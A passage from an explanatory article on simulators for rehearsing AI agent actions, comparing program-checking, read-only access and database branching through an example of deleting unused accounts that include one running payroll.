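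Programs written by two Claude models answered 4.4 percent of what-if questions incorrectly, for a total of 277 errors. In 207 of these errors, the program had exactly reproduced the run's history. Most of the errors followed a change in the probabilities that decide a case's route through the process, which had never varied in the records. Similarly, if a company has never deleted a service account, its records don't show what happens when one is deleted. A simulator could match the company's whole history and still wrongly predict that payroll will run after the deletion.

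Abdul-Muumin and colleagues' remedy, Vouch, changes an input and tests whether the program's output responds as the written rules require. It let through only 5 of the 277 wrong answers, but it also rejected 7.1 percent of the correct ones. A developer could test an accounts simulator the same way, by adding a service account to the record and checking whether deleting it stops payroll. This would catch a simulator that ignores the connection between the account and payroll, but only if the developer thought to test service accounts.

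### Reading the real state

To stop inventing facts, a simulator needs real ones from the company. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that can look them up during the simulation. It predicts the result of each proposed action without running it. Before each prediction, it can make up to six read-only requests to the real environment, such as opening a file or querying a database. It can also run a short program to assemble its reply, which avoids copying errors.

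A simulator that reads records one at a time can use each record to choose the next. For example, a customer's record identifies an account, the account identifies a policy, and the policy contains the exception that decides the outcome. If each of three steps leads to one of ten possible records, this simulator needs at most four requests. A simulator that had to choose all its records in advance would need nearly 1,000 requests to be right almost every time.

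Li and colleagues had agents rehearse tasks in the simulator, then measured how often the selected plan succeeded in the real environment. Across three benchmarks, the success rate was on average 40.07 percentage points higher than with Simia's method, which writes each reply in a single pass from a fixed prompt. It was 12.36 points higher than with Qwen-AgentWorld, the trained simulator that did poorly on GlobeBench. The program tool accounts for part of the gain, since results fell without it. These rates measure task completion, not how many hazards the readings exposed.

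The alternative is to copy the state into an isolated environment where the agent can make changes. Database engineers call such a copy a branch. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a separate, changeable state that is derived from a parent and shares as much unchanged data with it as possible. This sharing reduces the storage each copy needs, so agents can branch often. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at the database service Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid their changes 50 times as often.

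### The accounts case in each design

Suppose an agent asks each kind of simulator for accounts unused for 180 days. The real table still has thirteen such accounts, one of which runs payroll.

| Design | What the agent receives | Does the payroll account appear? |
|---|---|---|
| StateGen's record | The unused accounts in the scenario | Only if the scenario's author included it |
| Firefly's replay | The thirteen real rows, or an error | Yes, if someone recorded the query |
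| Era by Eon | The fictional company's unused accounts | Only if the generator produced a similar account |
| Belief-based model | The probability that a service account is on the list, if the agent asks | Only as a possibility, if the belief includes it |
| Read-only access | The thirteen real rows | Yes |
| Copied systems | The thirteen rows in the copy | Yes, if the copy is complete and recent |

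Even when the thirteenth row appears, the agent or the simulator still has to look up what the account does.

The designs also respond differently when the agent goes ahead with the deletion. Era by Eon rejects it because its simulators are read-only. StateGen would remove the accounts from its record and report success, and payroll would fail only if the scenario connected it to one of the deleted accounts.

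A simulator with read-only access would probably also report success, and the report would be correct. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change the state without producing informative output. The same is true of deleting an account. As with the trial runs described earlier, the harm would show only if the simulator also read the payroll job's settings or if a copy of that job ran.

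### What real state costs

The facts that make a simulation accurate are often confidential. Li and colleagues note that a company may hold millions of entries under different privacy and access rules, which can make a faithful copy impractical or forbidden. Read-only access avoids the copy but still exposes the data to the simulator. A company could hide the names and descriptions of its accounts, but then the simulator might not be able to distinguish the payroll account from the others.

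Partial copies cause their own errors. In an example from *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), an agent inspects a database from a Python session. If the developer branches only the database, the Python session keeps outdated information about the database. If the developer branches only the Python session, the agent's experimental changes leak into the shared database. In the accounts case, a copy of the accounts table without the payroll system would let the deletion succeed and show no harm. Copying everything would avoid these errors, but *Agentic Data Environments* describes it as too expensive.

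Real facts also go out of date. Firefly replays old weather reports and stock prices because its tasks need answers that stay the same. But an old copy is dangerous for an agent about to delete accounts. If an administrator started running payroll from an old account this morning, last night's copy would still show that account as unused.

Reading the live system shortly before acting reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Li and colleagues' formal model treats the real state as fixed while the simulator reads it, on the grounds that reading changes nothing. But in a working company, other people and programs keep changing it. The agent would need to check the accounts again just before the deletion, or the database would need to reject the deletion if any account had changed since the check.
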